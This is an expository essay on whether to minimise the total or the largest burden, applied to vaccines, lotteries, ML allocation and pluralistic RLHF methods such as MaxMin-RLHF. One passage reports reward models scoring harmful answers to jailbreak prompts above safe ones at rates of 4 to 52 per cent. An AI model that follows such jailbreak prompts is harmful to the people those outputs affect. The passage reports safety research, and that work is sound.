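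The philosopher Johann Frick argued in 2015 that a risky policy must be justifiable to each person given that person's own prospects. In one of his cases, a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of full health and a 0.1 per cent chance of death. If paralysis is a burden of 10 and death 1,000, each child's expected burden is 10 with the first vaccine and 1 with the second, so the second gives every child better prospects. But about 1,000 children will die, so the actual peak burden will almost certainly be 1,000 instead of 10. Frick thinks doctors may choose the risky vaccine, but not if they already know which 1,000 children it will fail to protect.

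Fleurbaey has defended judging by what people eventually bear. In the lottery between X and Y, the planner already knows that one resident will bear 10 and the other nothing, but not which resident will bear the burden. A planner who gives priority to the worst-off would choose Z over X if told that B would lose, and Z over Y if told that A would lose. Since the planner would choose Z in either case, the planner should choose Z now. The residents prefer the lottery only because each lacks this information. The gamble that affects both residents equally is different because it creates no inequality whatever happens, and it ranks above Z by average realised peak.

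Fleurbaey's argument is persuasive about the choice between Z and the lottery, but it gives no reason to prefer the lottery to X. A designer who shares Diamond's view can count the lack of any chance as a burden in itself. If being denied a chance adds 1 to B's burden under X, the average realised peak rises to 11 for X and stays at 10 for the lottery, while Z still has the lowest, at 6.

Expected burdens also depend on who makes the prediction, which matters for learned systems. Suppose a hospital adopts the risky vaccine, and a new model then identifies the 1,000 children the vaccine will not protect. Each of those children's expected burden rises from 1 to 1,000, although nothing in their bodies has changed. Under the expected burden rule, the policy was the best available before the prediction but is unacceptable afterwards. A hospital could therefore make its policy look better by not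 building the model. Judging policies by the average realised peak instead removes this incentive.

### Lotteries in deployed models

If a designer wants a guarantee that holds in every possible outcome, randomisation cannot help. *Randomized Online Fair Division* (2026) proves this for dividing goods that arrive one at a time. If a random procedure meets such a guarantee, some deterministic procedure does too. Giving each item to a person chosen at random is exactly fair in expectation, but with two people and ten items, one person gets everything about once in 500 attempts. Researchers in this field often require exact fairness in expectation and a weaker standard in every outcome. A planner could similarly allow a lottery over sites only if no outcome has a peak above 7, which would rule out the lottery between X and Y.

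Some minimax methods randomly draw a new model for every decision. This brings each group's error rate close to its expected value, but it does much less for an individual, who may apply for a mortgage only once. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) records the objection that people have their decisions randomised because they are unlucky, not because their cases are uncertain. It adds that randomising wastes information the system already has.

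*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) largely answers both objections by tying the randomness to uncertainty. It notes that schools, medical schools and hospitals with scarce COVID-19 treatments have already used lotteries, and it finds that many forms of randomisation barely reduce accuracy. The loss in expected benefit depends on how close the candidates are. If two patients have predicted chances of benefiting of 81 and 80 per cent, an even lottery for one treatment lowers the expected benefit by half a percentage point. If the chances are 90 and 30 per cent, the loss is 30 points.

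Lotteries can reduce the peak realised burden as well when many institutions make similar decisions. Suppose 100 equally qualified people apply to ten lenders, and each lender can accept only 50. If all the lenders use the same model, all ten refuse the same 50 people. If each lender draws lots separately, each person can expect five refusals, and the unluckiest applicant will usually have eight or nine.

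### How people perceive allocations of risk

People do not seem to judge risks by either measure alone. In *On Modeling Human Perceptions of Allocation Policies with Uncertain Outcomes*, Heidari, Barocas and colleagues (2021) consider one unit of harm that must fall on one of 100 equally deserving people. A policymaker could choose Bob, toss a coin between Bob and Chloe, draw lots among three people, or draw lots among all 100. The expected total and the realised peak are 1 in every case, but the highest expected burden on any one person falls from 1 when the policymaker chooses Bob to 0.01 when all 100 share the risk.

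Heidari and colleagues suggest that many people would prefer something in between. Singling out Bob seems cruel, but a lottery among all 100 makes everybody worry. They explain this with probability weighting, a finding from behavioural economics that people tend to treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. One standard curve replaces a probability $p$ with

$$w(p) = e^{-(-\ln p)^{0.65}}.$$

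Adding up the weighted probabilities gives a perceived total harm of 1 if Bob is chosen, 0.91 if a coin toss decides, 1.04 if three people share the risk and 6.7 if all 100 do. The coin toss therefore seems least harmful. Heidari and colleagues prove for a broad class of such curves that the perceived total is lowest when a few people share the risk and most people face none.

The main real example is conscription in the United States. Men could once be drafted at any time from age 18 until they turned 26. The government later changed the order so that men were drafted first in the year they turned 20, with a lottery by birthday. This made the risk higher in that year and lower afterwards. The Selective Service System, which runs the draft, described the earlier uncertainty as harmful in itself, although reducing it need not change the number of men drafted.

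This evidence comes from a model and policy examples, not from an experiment in which people chose between allocations. The prediction also depends heavily on how people treat very small risks. Beckers and colleagues quote the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's finding that people either exaggerate such risks or ignore them, and argue that the second pattern fits some cases better. If people treat a 1 per cent risk as zero, the perceived harm of the lottery among all 100 falls from 6.7 to zero, and the lottery becomes the most attractive policy instead of the least.

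## Whose burden counts when a language model learns from many people?

A chatbot's developers have no record of whom an answer helped or hurt, unlike a bank, which can look up how many good applicants it refused. Instead, they ask many people which of two answers they prefer and train the model on these choices. These people want different things, and the standard training method combines their choices before anyone has decided whether to minimise the total burden or the largest one.

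### What pooled comparisons add up

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a language model to imitate good answers. Raters then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the developers use these choices to fit a reward model, a second network that scores each answer. Finally, they train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for differing too much from the model they started with.

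Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}},$$

where $r$ is the score. An answer that scores 1 higher than another wins 73 per cent of comparisons, and one that scores 2 higher wins 88 per cent. The formula has one score for everybody, so when raters disagree, the score has to strike some balance between them.

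Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) work out that balance in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They prove that if the data are unlimited and every pair of answers is equally likely to come up, the reward model ranks answers by Borda count, an old voting rule that scores each answer by its average win rate against the others. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes the broader point that any objective for learning from preferences implicitly defines a collective decision rule.

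Suppose three of five raters rank A above B above C, and the other two rank B above C above A. A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with each rival. B wins only 40 per cent against A but 100 per cent against C, an average of 70 per cent, so the reward model puts B first. Without C, A would have come first, so the ranking of A and B depends on which other answers the developers test. It also depends on how they collect the data. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) cites a 2025 result that RLHF does follow the majority if a single rater judges each pair.

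The Borda count adds up raters' rankings, not their welfare. As Siththaranjan and colleagues show, each rater contributes only an answer's position in their ranking. An answer that a rater ranks last therefore gets the same score from that rater whether it would ruin them or they merely like it least.

Their main example is a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Low-income students need to hear about the Pell Grant, a form of financial aid, while high-income students find the information a slight nuisance. Suppose that 80 of 100 students have high incomes and that mentioning the grant places a burden of 1 on each of them, while leaving it out places a burden of 20 on each of the other 20. Mentioning the grant gives a total burden of 80 and a peak of 1, compared with 400 and 20 for leaving it out, so both the sum and the maximum favour mentioning it. But 80 per cent of raters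 prefer the answer without it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Minimising the true sum of burdens would have prevented this failure, although critics of RLHF sometimes describe failures of this kind as utilitarian.

The comparisons don't determine this sum. If leaving out the grant put a burden of 2 instead of 20 on each low-income student, the total would be 40 and leaving it out would be the better option by the sum, yet every rater would make the same choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only such comparisons can always recover the ranking by average utility.

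In this example, raters always choose the answer that is better for them. Real raters are less consistent, but they make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, so their choices contain some information about how much they care. But this effect is limited. If the students' choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula, high-income students would reject the grant information 73 per cent of the time and low-income students almost never, yet the answer without it would still win about 58 per cent of comparisons. Pooling does recover the ranking by average utility in one important case, when raters disagree only because of random noise of the same kind for every answer.

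Sometimes no single scoring of the answers fits the raters' majority preferences. Suppose three equal groups of raters rank the answers A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two thirds of raters then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so A would have to score higher than itself. Dong and colleagues prove that a more detailed representation of the answers can make this worse, because a reward model that distinguishes more answers also has more of these cycles to fit. On several real datasets, the model's error was often lowest with a representation of intermediate size, so a bigger reward model doesn't resolve conflicts between raters.

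### Training for the group with the lowest reward

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, replace the single reward with one for each group of raters and train the language model to maximise the lowest. They begin with what they call an impossibility result. For each group, they define an alignment gap, which is the reward the group would get from a model trained only for it, minus the reward it gets from the model trained on pooled feedback. They prove that

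$$\text{gap}_u \ \ge\ c\,\epsilon_u\,(1-\eta_u),$$

where $\eta_u$ is group $u$'s share of the raters, $\epsilon_u$ measures how unusual its preferences are, and $c$ depends on the reward model's features and the strength of the training penalty.

The factor $1-\eta_u$ comes from averaging. Suppose 80 per cent of raters belong to a group that prefers the first of two answers 90 per cent of the time, and the rest prefer it 20 per cent of the time. The pooled rate is 76 per cent, which is 14 points from the majority's rate and 56 points from the minority's. The minority is a quarter of the majority's size, so its error is four times as large. The proof outline squares this error, which suggests that the product in the bound should be squared too. That would weaken the bound but not change its direction.

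The theorem is better read as showing that, under pooling, the burden of conflicting preferences falls on small groups with unusual preferences. It doesn't show that using several rewards eliminates this burden. When groups want different things, any single model leaves at least one of them short of what a model of its own would provide. In the siting example, the minimax site Z leaves both residents 6 short of their own best.

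MaxMin-RLHF requires data on which comparisons came from the same rater, but not on which group each rater belongs to. The designer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. The algorithm assigns every rater to the model that best predicts that rater's choices, refits each model to the raters assigned to it, and repeats. For example, suppose one model gives a rater's three choices probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and another gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The products are about 0.50 and 0.12, so the rater joins the first model's group.

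The language model, written $\pi$, then has the objective

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{u}\ \mathbb{E}\,[\,r_u(x,y)\,]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $r_u(x,y)$ is group $u$'s reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and the last term is the penalty for straying from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In each round, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and trains the model for that group alone. These are adaptive weights of the most extreme kind.

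In the first experiment, the small language model GPT-2 wrote film reviews. A simulated majority of 80 per cent preferred positive reviews, and the other 20 per cent preferred short ones. Training with a single reward made the reviews positive but left them longer than the minority wanted, while MaxMin-RLHF made them both positive and short. The two aims hardly conflict, since the majority didn't care about length and the minority didn't care about tone.

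The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, and raters simulated by GPT-4. Each of three tests paired two groups with contrasting preferences, and the algorithm sorted all the raters correctly within four rounds. A single reward model trained on equal numbers from the first pair predicted 67 per cent of one group's choices and 70 per cent of the other's. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, it predicted 72 per cent of the majority's choices and 42 per cent of the minority's. The minority figure is worse than guessing, so the reward model was steering answers away from what that group wanted.

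Chakraborty and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to judge, from each group's point of view, how often the trained model's answer beat the original model's. The table gives the win rates in per cent. The last column lists the larger group first.

| Pair of groups | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57.5 and 60.0 | 56.0 and 52.0 | 55.1 and 45.1 |
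| Second | 54.5 and 56.0 | 53.7 and 54.0 | 54.0 and 46.0 |
| Third | 57.8 and 55.6 | 55.9 and 52.6 | 56.0 and 45.0 |

MaxMin-RLHF raised the lower win rate by 9 to 12 points compared with the ten-to-one reward. Most of that improvement came from balancing the data, since a single reward trained on equal groups already raised it by 7 or 8 points. The middle column is the fairer comparison because MaxMin-RLHF's own raters were split evenly between the groups. MaxMin-RLHF beat that baseline for all six groups, but by as little as 0.8 points, and with only 50 test prompts the standard error of a win rate is about 7 points. None of the baselines added up the two separately fitted rewards, so we can't tell from these experiments how much of the benefit came from keeping the groups apart and how much came from maximising the minimum.

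### When each comparison carries a label

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, assume that the developer knows which party (an individual or a group of stakeholders) made each comparison. They fit a reward for each party and choose one policy for everybody under the utilitarian rule, the egalitarian rule or the Nash rule, which maximises the product of the parties' rewards.

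Their opening example has three answers and two parties of equal size. Answer A gives the parties rewards of 1 and 0, B gives them 1/2 each, and C gives them 0 and 1. Pooled comparisons split evenly between every two answers, so a single reward cannot identify B as the compromise. The Nash and egalitarian rules select B, but the utilitarian rule does not, because all three answers have the same total reward. Keeping the parties' rewards separate helps here only if the developer also uses a rule that is sensitive to how rewards are distributed.

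When rewards are estimated from limited data, a policy may look good only because nobody has tested it. Zhong and colleagues guard against this by judging each policy on the least favourable rewards that still fit the comparisons. They prove the same form of error bound for all three rules. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per party, so halving it takes about four times as much data. By this measure, at least, a developer can't defend the sum by arguing that the minimum is harder to estimate.

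A simulation of the Nash version used 24 parties in three clusters, and half the parties supplied twice as many comparisons as the rest. Pooling the data left a substantial loss no matter how many comparisons there were. Giving every party equal total weight didn't help, because one reward could not represent three clusters with different preferences. The simulation had only three prompts and nine possible answers, so it illustrates the theory but does not show that the method works for a language model.

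The theory also assumes that raters answer honestly. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the Borda count can reward people for misreporting their preferences, and Zhong and colleagues cite 2025 work by Kleine Buening and others showing that explicit welfare rules, including their own, can also reward misreporting. Other recent work they cite reduces the computation such rules require or extends them to users who don't fall into fixed groups.

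In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) build on direct preference optimisation, which uses no separate reward model and instead adjusts the language model until its own probabilities for the answers predict the raters' choices. The burden on a group is its average prediction loss, and the method adapts the groups' weights much as group DRO does. They report that it improved results for the worst-served groups on survey data about global opinions, but acknowledge that the objective may be too conservative and may reduce average performance.

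Unlike MaxMin-RLHF, this method adds the group's name or description to the prompt, so the model can give each group a different answer. Ramesh and colleagues show that with the group in the prompt, the policy that maximises the lowest group reward is the same one that ordinary training would find. The groups compete only because they share one network and a limited set of examples. The method doesn't address the harder conflict that arises when a public chatbot must give everyone the same answer to a question about, say, abortion law.

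Prediction loss is also an odd measure of how badly a group fares. Suppose the members of one group split evenly over every pair of answers, while 95 per cent of another group agree on each pair. Even with perfect predictions, the first group's loss would be 0.69, while the second's could be as low as 0.20. If the second group's loss rose to 0.60, the method would treat the first group as worst off, even though its loss could not be reduced. Measuring each group's loss from its own minimum would give the second group priority instead.

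### The missing zero point

MaxMin-RLHF has a similar problem with its rewards. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score in a group's reward model changes none of its predictions. We therefore can't tell from comparisons between answers whether one group is better off than another. The maximum depends on this information but the sum doesn't, as the earlier comparison of scales showed.

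Suppose a developer can choose between two new answers, P and Q, and the old model gave answer R. Group 1 prefers P to Q, and Q to R, 88 per cent of the time. Group 2 prefers Q to each of the others 73 per cent of the time and is indifferent between P and R. These figures fix the differences between scores. The table compares two ways of setting the zero point. It lists group 1's reward first, and higher rewards are better.

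| Answer | Rewards if R scores 0 | Lowest | Rewards if each group's favourite scores 0 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (4, 0) | 0 | (0, −1) | −1 |
| Q | (2, 1) | 1 | (−2, 0) | −2 |
| R | (0, 0) | 0 | (−4, −1) | −4 |

With the first zero, group 2 is worse off under both new answers, and maximising the lowest reward selects Q. With the second, group 1 is worse off under Q, and the same rule selects P. Both sets of scores fit the comparisons perfectly, so collecting more comparisons wouldn't help. The sum of the rewards is 1 higher for P than for Q in both cases.

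The sum has its own difficulty, which is that the same difference in scores may represent more welfare in one group than in another. A group's scores are close together if its members care little about the choice, but also if they answer carelessly or disagree among themselves. If group 2's differences represented three times as much welfare, the totals with R at zero would be 4 for P and 5 for Q, and the sum would select Q.

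MaxMin-RLHF compares the groups' fitted rewards directly, and the published algorithm does not put them on a common scale. Which group it protects may therefore depend on arbitrary details such as how each reward model was initialised. Its theorem measures how far each group falls short of its own best model, while its objective uses the level of the reward. A method that minimised the largest shortfall would choose P in the table, regardless of where each group's reward scale has its zero.

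Zhong and colleagues explicitly add the same constant to every party's reward, and they point out that it doesn't affect the comparisons but can change which policy is best. The egalitarian rule depends on the assumption that all the parties share the constant, but not on its size, since a shared constant raises every party's reward equally. Under the Nash rule, the size matters as well. If one policy gives two parties rewards of 0 and 4 and another gives them 1 and 2, adding 1 to each reward makes the products 5 and 6, so the second policy wins. Adding 10 makes them 140 and 132, so the first wins.

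A developer could settle the matter by convention, but each convention carries a moral judgement:

- Setting the old model's answer to zero protects whoever has gained least from the change. That may be a group the old model already served well.
- Setting each group's favourite answer to zero protects whoever has the largest complaint, even if that group is better off than everyone else.
- Scaling each group's rewards to run from 0 to 1 treats every group's stakes as equal, so a trivial preference about style can count as much as a need for financial aid.

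Other kinds of data could narrow the choice. Raters could score answers on a scale with concrete descriptions, such as "useless to me" or "good enough to act on". Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitting a model to numerical utilities, instead of comparisons, recovers the average utility even when the raters' identities are unknown. This helps only if the same number means the same thing to different people. A developer could also record outcomes, such as whether students applied for the grant and could afford college, or ask people who understand both situations whether they would rather be in group 1 or group 2 when the chatbot gives answer Q. Such judgements compare levels of welfare directly, though people will make them less reliably than choices about their own answers.

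### Raters and the people an answer affects

Even a perfect measure of the raters' welfare would leave out people who never rated anything. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, compare raters with voters and note that the raters may not represent the wider population. Voters are supposed to be the people who will live with an election's result, but developers choose raters for other reasons, and an answer can harm someone who doesn't use the chatbot.

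Suppose a user asks for help with an angry post about a neighbour. One draft pleases both groups of raters, giving each a burden of 0, but it contains a false accusation that places a burden of 10 on the neighbour. A milder draft places a burden of 1 on each group and none on the neighbour. If only the raters count, the sum and the maximum both select the first draft. If the neighbour counts too, the sums are 10 and 2 and the maximums are 10 and 1, so both rules select the milder draft.

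Researchers often don't specify whose burdens count. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a review of methods for serving people with different values, classifies several of these methods as defining an objective but leaving the "human reference unspecified". In the larger MaxMin-RLHF experiment, GPT-4 simulated the raters, so the rewards did not measure any actual person's burden.

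Raters can also judge on behalf of others. In a dataset that Anthropic released in 2022, some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on these judgements and tested them on pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to get a chatbot to produce harmful content. The models scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 52 per cent of pairs after training on helpfulness judgements alone, 4 per cent after training on harmlessness judgements alone and 25 per cent after training on both without labels to distinguish them.

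Their remedy resembles the peak burden rule. The reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one, and the developer uses a value near the bottom of the range. An answer that is very helpful but also harmful has a wide range and therefore a low score. The better of two versions cut the rate from 25 to 13 per cent, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 per cent. The experiment did not train a chatbot with these reward models. The remedy also protects outsiders only from harms that a rater can recognise, and a rater who reads the post about the neighbour cannot know that the accusation is false.

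## Which rules lie between the sum and the maximum?

A designer may want severe burdens to count for more without letting them override everything else. The main ways are to raise burdens to a power before adding them, to weight them by rank, to minimise the total while keeping every burden under a cap, or to add a small multiple of the sum to the maximum. Each rule has a parameter that moves it towards the sum or the maximum, and the designer must set it on moral grounds.

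### Power sums

A power sum gives an option the score

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i^{\,p}, \qquad p \ge 1.$$

One family of rules raises each burden to a power $p$ and adds the results. At $p = 1$ this is the plain sum, and a higher $p$ gives more priority to severe burdens. At $p = 2$, one burden of 10 scores 100, so it takes more than 100 burdens of 1 to outweigh it. At $p = 6$, it takes more than a million.

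The same power does far less to stop burdens that are almost as bad from outweighing the worst one. At $p = 6$, a burden of 9 scores 531,441, so two burdens of 9 outweigh one of 10. No finite power will satisfy someone who thinks headaches can never outweigh a death, because enough copies of any positive burden outweigh a larger one.

Salas-Molina, Bistaffa and Rodríguez-Aguilar (2024), in *A General Approach for Computing a Consensus in Group Decision Making*, treat $p$ as an ethical parameter. They look for a collective judgement that is as close as possible to the members' own judgements, so each person's burden is their distance from the result. They associate $p = 1$ with Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism and $p = \infty$ with Rawls, and find that most values in between are hard to interpret. A designer could choose $p$ by asking how many burdens of 1 should balance one burden of 10. If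 the answer is 1,000, then $p = 3$. But this also fixes every other trade-off, so eight burdens of 5 must balance one of 10 even if the designer disagrees.

To compare a power sum with the maximum, take its $p$-th root, which gives the *p*-norm. The root doesn't change the ranking. As with the plain sum, the total of the powers lies between its largest term and $n$ times that term, so

$$\max_i b_i \;\le\; \Bigl(\sum_i b_i^{\,p}\Bigr)^{1/p} \;\le\; n^{1/p}\max_i b_i.$$

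The option with the lowest power sum therefore has a peak at most $n^{1/p}$ times the lowest peak available. With a million subjects and $p = 6$, this factor is 10, and the example above reaches it, since one burden of 10 ties with a million burdens of 1. To guarantee a peak within 1 per cent of the lowest, the designer needs

$$p \ge \frac{\ln 1{,}000{,}000}{\ln 1.01} \approx 1{,}390.$$

Ordinary computer arithmetic cannot store $10^{1390}$. Dividing every burden by the largest one avoids this, but a person whose burden is 3 per cent below the peak then adds only $0.97^{1390}$, or about $4 \times 10^{-19}$, to the score. At such a high power, the rule is equivalent to the maximum for most practical purposes.

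A steep enough power, like the exponential score described earlier, reproduces leximin exactly if the population is fixed and burdens have finitely many possible levels. For 1,000 people with whole-number burdens from 0 to 10, $p = 66$ is enough, because one burden of 10 then scores higher than 1,000 burdens of 9 combined, and the ratios between lower levels are larger. With a million people, $p$ has to rise to 132.

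### Rank weights

Fixed weights belong to named people, whereas rank weights belong to positions. If $b_{(1)} \ge b_{(2)} \ge \dots \ge b_{(n)}$ are the burdens sorted from highest to lowest, the score is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\, b_{(k)}, \qquad w_1 \ge w_2 \ge \dots \ge w_n \ge 0.$$

Computer scientists call such rules ordered weighted averages, and economists call them generalised Gini functions. Equal weights give the sum. Putting all the weight on the first position gives the maximum, and sharing it equally among the first few positions gives the tail average.

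Rank weights can select Z in the siting example, but no fixed weights can. If the worse-off resident has a weight of 1 and the other a weight of $w$, X and Y each score 10, and Z scores $6 + 6w$. The rule selects Z whenever $w$ is below two thirds. The weight of 1 falls on B under X and on A under Y, so the rule penalises both X and Y.

When burdens are weighted by rank, the weight on one person's burden depends on everyone else's, so these rules can violate separability, as the maximum does. Suppose the weights for three people are 5, 3 and 1, from the largest burden to the smallest, which is the pattern behind the Gini index of inequality. Two of the people bear either (6, 3) or (5, 5), and the third bears 0 either way. The scores are 39 and 40, so (6, 3) is better because its score is lower. If the third person bears 10 instead, that burden gets the weight of 5 and the other two get 3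 and 1. The first two people's burdens then contribute 21 or 20, so (5, 5) is better.

The designer also has to decide how the weights change as the population grows. One method fixes the weight of each position, starting with the largest burden, for example at 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. These weights never add up to more than 2, so no number of burdens below 5 can outweigh a single burden of 10. This achieves much of the aim of limited aggregation, and because every option has a single score, the ranking cannot contain cycles. But it violates replication invariance, because copying the population can reverse the ranking. With two people, (10, 0) scores 10 and (7, 7) scores 10.5, so (10, 0) is better because its score is lower. If the designer copies the population, (10, 10, 0, 0) scores 15 and is worse than four burdens of 7, which score about 13.1. Fleurbaey and Tungodden's theorem implies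 that some violation of this kind is unavoidable for a consistent rule that meets their other conditions.

The alternative attaches weights to shares of the population, as the Gini pattern does. Copying the population then changes nothing, but the most affected person loses almost all special protection. Among ten million people, the first and second positions have nearly identical weights, so eleven burdens of 1 outweigh one burden of 10, as they do under the plain sum.

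The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended a rank-weighted form of utilitarianism using a social contract. The parties reason as if each had an equal chance of being anyone, an assumption adapted from Harsanyi. Buchak says that her rule escapes Rawls's complaint that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons. Weithman, in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, replies that both the equal-chance assumption and another hypothesis her defence depends on are untenable. This defence of rank weights is therefore subject to the older dispute about what people would choose behind a veil.

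### A cap on the peak

A designer can also set a limit $c$ that no burden may exceed, and minimise the total among the options that remain:

$$\text{minimise } \sum_i b_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_i b_i \le c.$$

In the siting example, a cap of at least 6 but below 10 excludes X and Y, so the system selects Z. A cap of 10 or more allows all three sites, and minimizing the sum selects X or Y. A cap below 6 excludes all three sites, so the system needs a second rule for that case, such as choosing the site with the lowest peak.

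Below the cap, the rule gives no priority to the worst-off. With a cap of 10, it ranks (9.9, 0) above (5, 5) because its total is 0.1 lower. A small change in the cap can also change the decision, as happens at 10 in the siting example.

One advantage is that the designer can calculate how much lowering the peak raises the total, and use that to decide how tight to make the cap. In the earlier example with burdens of $t^2$ for A and $4(1-t)^2$ for B, the lowest total is 0.80, with a peak of 0.64. A cap of 0.50 raises the total to 0.84, and the tightest possible cap, about 0.44, raises it to 0.89. Lowering the peak from 0.64 to 0.50 therefore adds about 0.31 to the total per unit of reduction, while lowering it from 0.50 to 0.44 adds about 0.82 per unit.

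Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, give reasons to avoid thresholds. A designer may not know the right level in advance, and priority that declines gradually may fit the designer's aims better than priority that stops at a line. They study learning systems with several objectives, each of which could represent one person's preferences. Their preferred rule transforms each objective's score $x$, where negative numbers are losses, and then averages the results. With its scaling constant set to 1, the transformation is

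$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \ln(x+1) & \text{if } x > 0,\\ 1 - e^{-x} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A loss of 3 becomes about −19.1, while a gain of 3 becomes about 1.4, so it takes fourteen such gains to make up for one such loss. In small simulated grid worlds, agents using this rule learned faster than agents using an existing threshold method, but faster learning doesn't show whether fourteen to one is a fair exchange.

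Smith and colleagues also describe a problem with strict maximin. When a system has dozens of objectives, almost every action will make at least one of them slightly worse, so doing nothing, if it is an option, usually ranks highest. A cap that allows small losses avoids this, as does their gradual rule.

### The maximum plus a little of the sum

The last compromise scores an option by

$$\max_i b_i + \varepsilon \sum_i b_i,$$

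where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. In the siting example, X scores $10 + 10\varepsilon$ and Z scores $6 + 12\varepsilon$, so the rule selects Z for any $\varepsilon$ below 2. Unlike the plain maximum, it prefers (6, 2) to (6, 6). It is also a rank-weighted rule, with a weight of $1 + \varepsilon$ on the highest burden and $\varepsilon$ on every other.

Whether a given $\varepsilon$ is small enough depends on the size of the population. If a million people can each bear between 0 and 10, the totals of two options can differ by up to 10 million. For a difference of 0.01 in the peak to always decide between them, $\varepsilon$ must be below one in a billion. Replacing the sum with the average removes the dependence on population size, and the limit becomes one in a thousand.

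Designers who want a more even mixture of the total and the peak can underestimate how much the total dominates. Suppose 1,000 people have an average burden of 2 and a peak of 10. If the objective simply adds the total to the peak, a 1 per cent change in the total changes the objective by 20, twice the entire peak term. Salas-Molina and colleagues found that the utilitarian term similarly dominated an unadjusted mixture in a standard test problem. They corrected this bias by putting the terms on comparable scales before combining them.

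### How the rules compare

The table applies each rule to three choices in a population of ten million. Anyone not mentioned bears nothing. The second column shows how many burdens of 1 outweigh one burden of 10. The third shows how many people's burdens the rule would raise from 1 to 2 to lower one person's from 10 to 9. In the last column, one person bears 10 whatever happens, and the choice affects only two others.

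| Rule | Burdens of 1 that outweigh a 10 | People it would burden for one person's relief | (10, 9, 0) or (10, 5, 5)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | More than 10 | None | (10, 9, 0) |
| Power sum, $p = 2$ | More than 100 | 6 | (10, 5, 5) |
| Power sum, $p = 6$ | More than 1,000,000 | 7,437 | (10, 5, 5) |
| Rank weights 1, 1/2, 1/4, … | No number | Any number | (10, 5, 5) |
| Gini rank weights | More than 10 | 1 | (10, 9, 0) |
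| Cap of 9 | No number | Any number | Forbids both |
| Maximum plus 0.001 × sum | More than 9,010 | 1,000 | (10, 9, 0) |
| Maximum | No number | Any number | Tie |

The cap is the riskiest choice when one person's burden is very hard to reduce. If the cap is 9 and that person's burden is 10, the system must lower it to 9 however much this burdens the others, and if the system can't do so, no option satisfies the rule. A larger population is more likely to include someone whose burden the system cannot bring down to the cap. With a power sum, the system stops reducing the worst-off person's burden once doing so would burden others too much, and it still protects the second worst-off person when nothing can help the first. The maximum plus a small sum also sets such a limit, but it treats everyone below the peak as the plain sum does.

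These results favour power sums when the population varies or some burdens may be impossible to reduce. A cap is easier to defend when there is a recognised limit, such as a toxic dose, and the designer knows the system can meet it.

### What groups chose behind a veil

Rawls and Harsanyi each predicted what people would choose if they did not know their own position. To test the predictions, Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, report 98 experiments with groups of five students in Canada, the United States and Poland. The students studied four rules for distributing income:

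- maximise the lowest income;
- maximise the average income;
- maximise the average while guaranteeing a floor that the group sets;
- maximise the average while limiting the gap between the richest and poorest.

In the basic design, students first practised by choosing rules on their own. After each choice, they drew an income class at random and received $1 for every $10,000 of income. Each group then discussed the rules and voted by secret ballot. If the vote was unanimous, the group's rule determined which income distributions the researchers could use to pay them. If not, the researchers chose a distribution at random. Either way, nobody knew which income class they would get.

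If burden means falling short of some income, a floor on income is a cap on burden. Of the 81 groups that chose a rule, one chose to maximise the lowest income, ten chose to maximise the average, and about 78 per cent chose a floor. Seven other groups, all in Poland, did not agree on a rule, but the organisers there had stopped the discussion after five minutes.

One practice problem shows why a floor is attractive. The table gives three of its four distributions, with averages calculated on the assumption that the classes are equal in size.

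| Income class | Distribution 1 | Distribution 3 | Distribution 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | $32,000 | $31,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium high | $27,000 | $24,000 | $20,000 |
| Medium | $24,000 | $21,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium low | $13,000 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Low | $12,000 | $14,000 | $15,000 |
| Average | $21,600 | $21,200 | $18,200 |

Maximising the average selects distribution 1, and maximising the lowest income selects distribution 4. A floor of $14,000 selects distribution 3. Compared with distribution 1, distribution 3 raises the lowest income by $2,000 and lowers the average by only $400. Moving from distribution 3 to distribution 4 would raise the lowest income by another $1,000 but lower the average by $3,000.

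The groups agreed much less about where to set the floor. The mean floor was between $10,000 and $11,500 at the three North American universities and almost $20,000 in Warsaw. A floor of $11,000 would have no effect in the problem above, because even distribution 1 satisfies it. In another of the practice problems, it would rule out the distribution with the highest average, which left the lowest class with $6,000.

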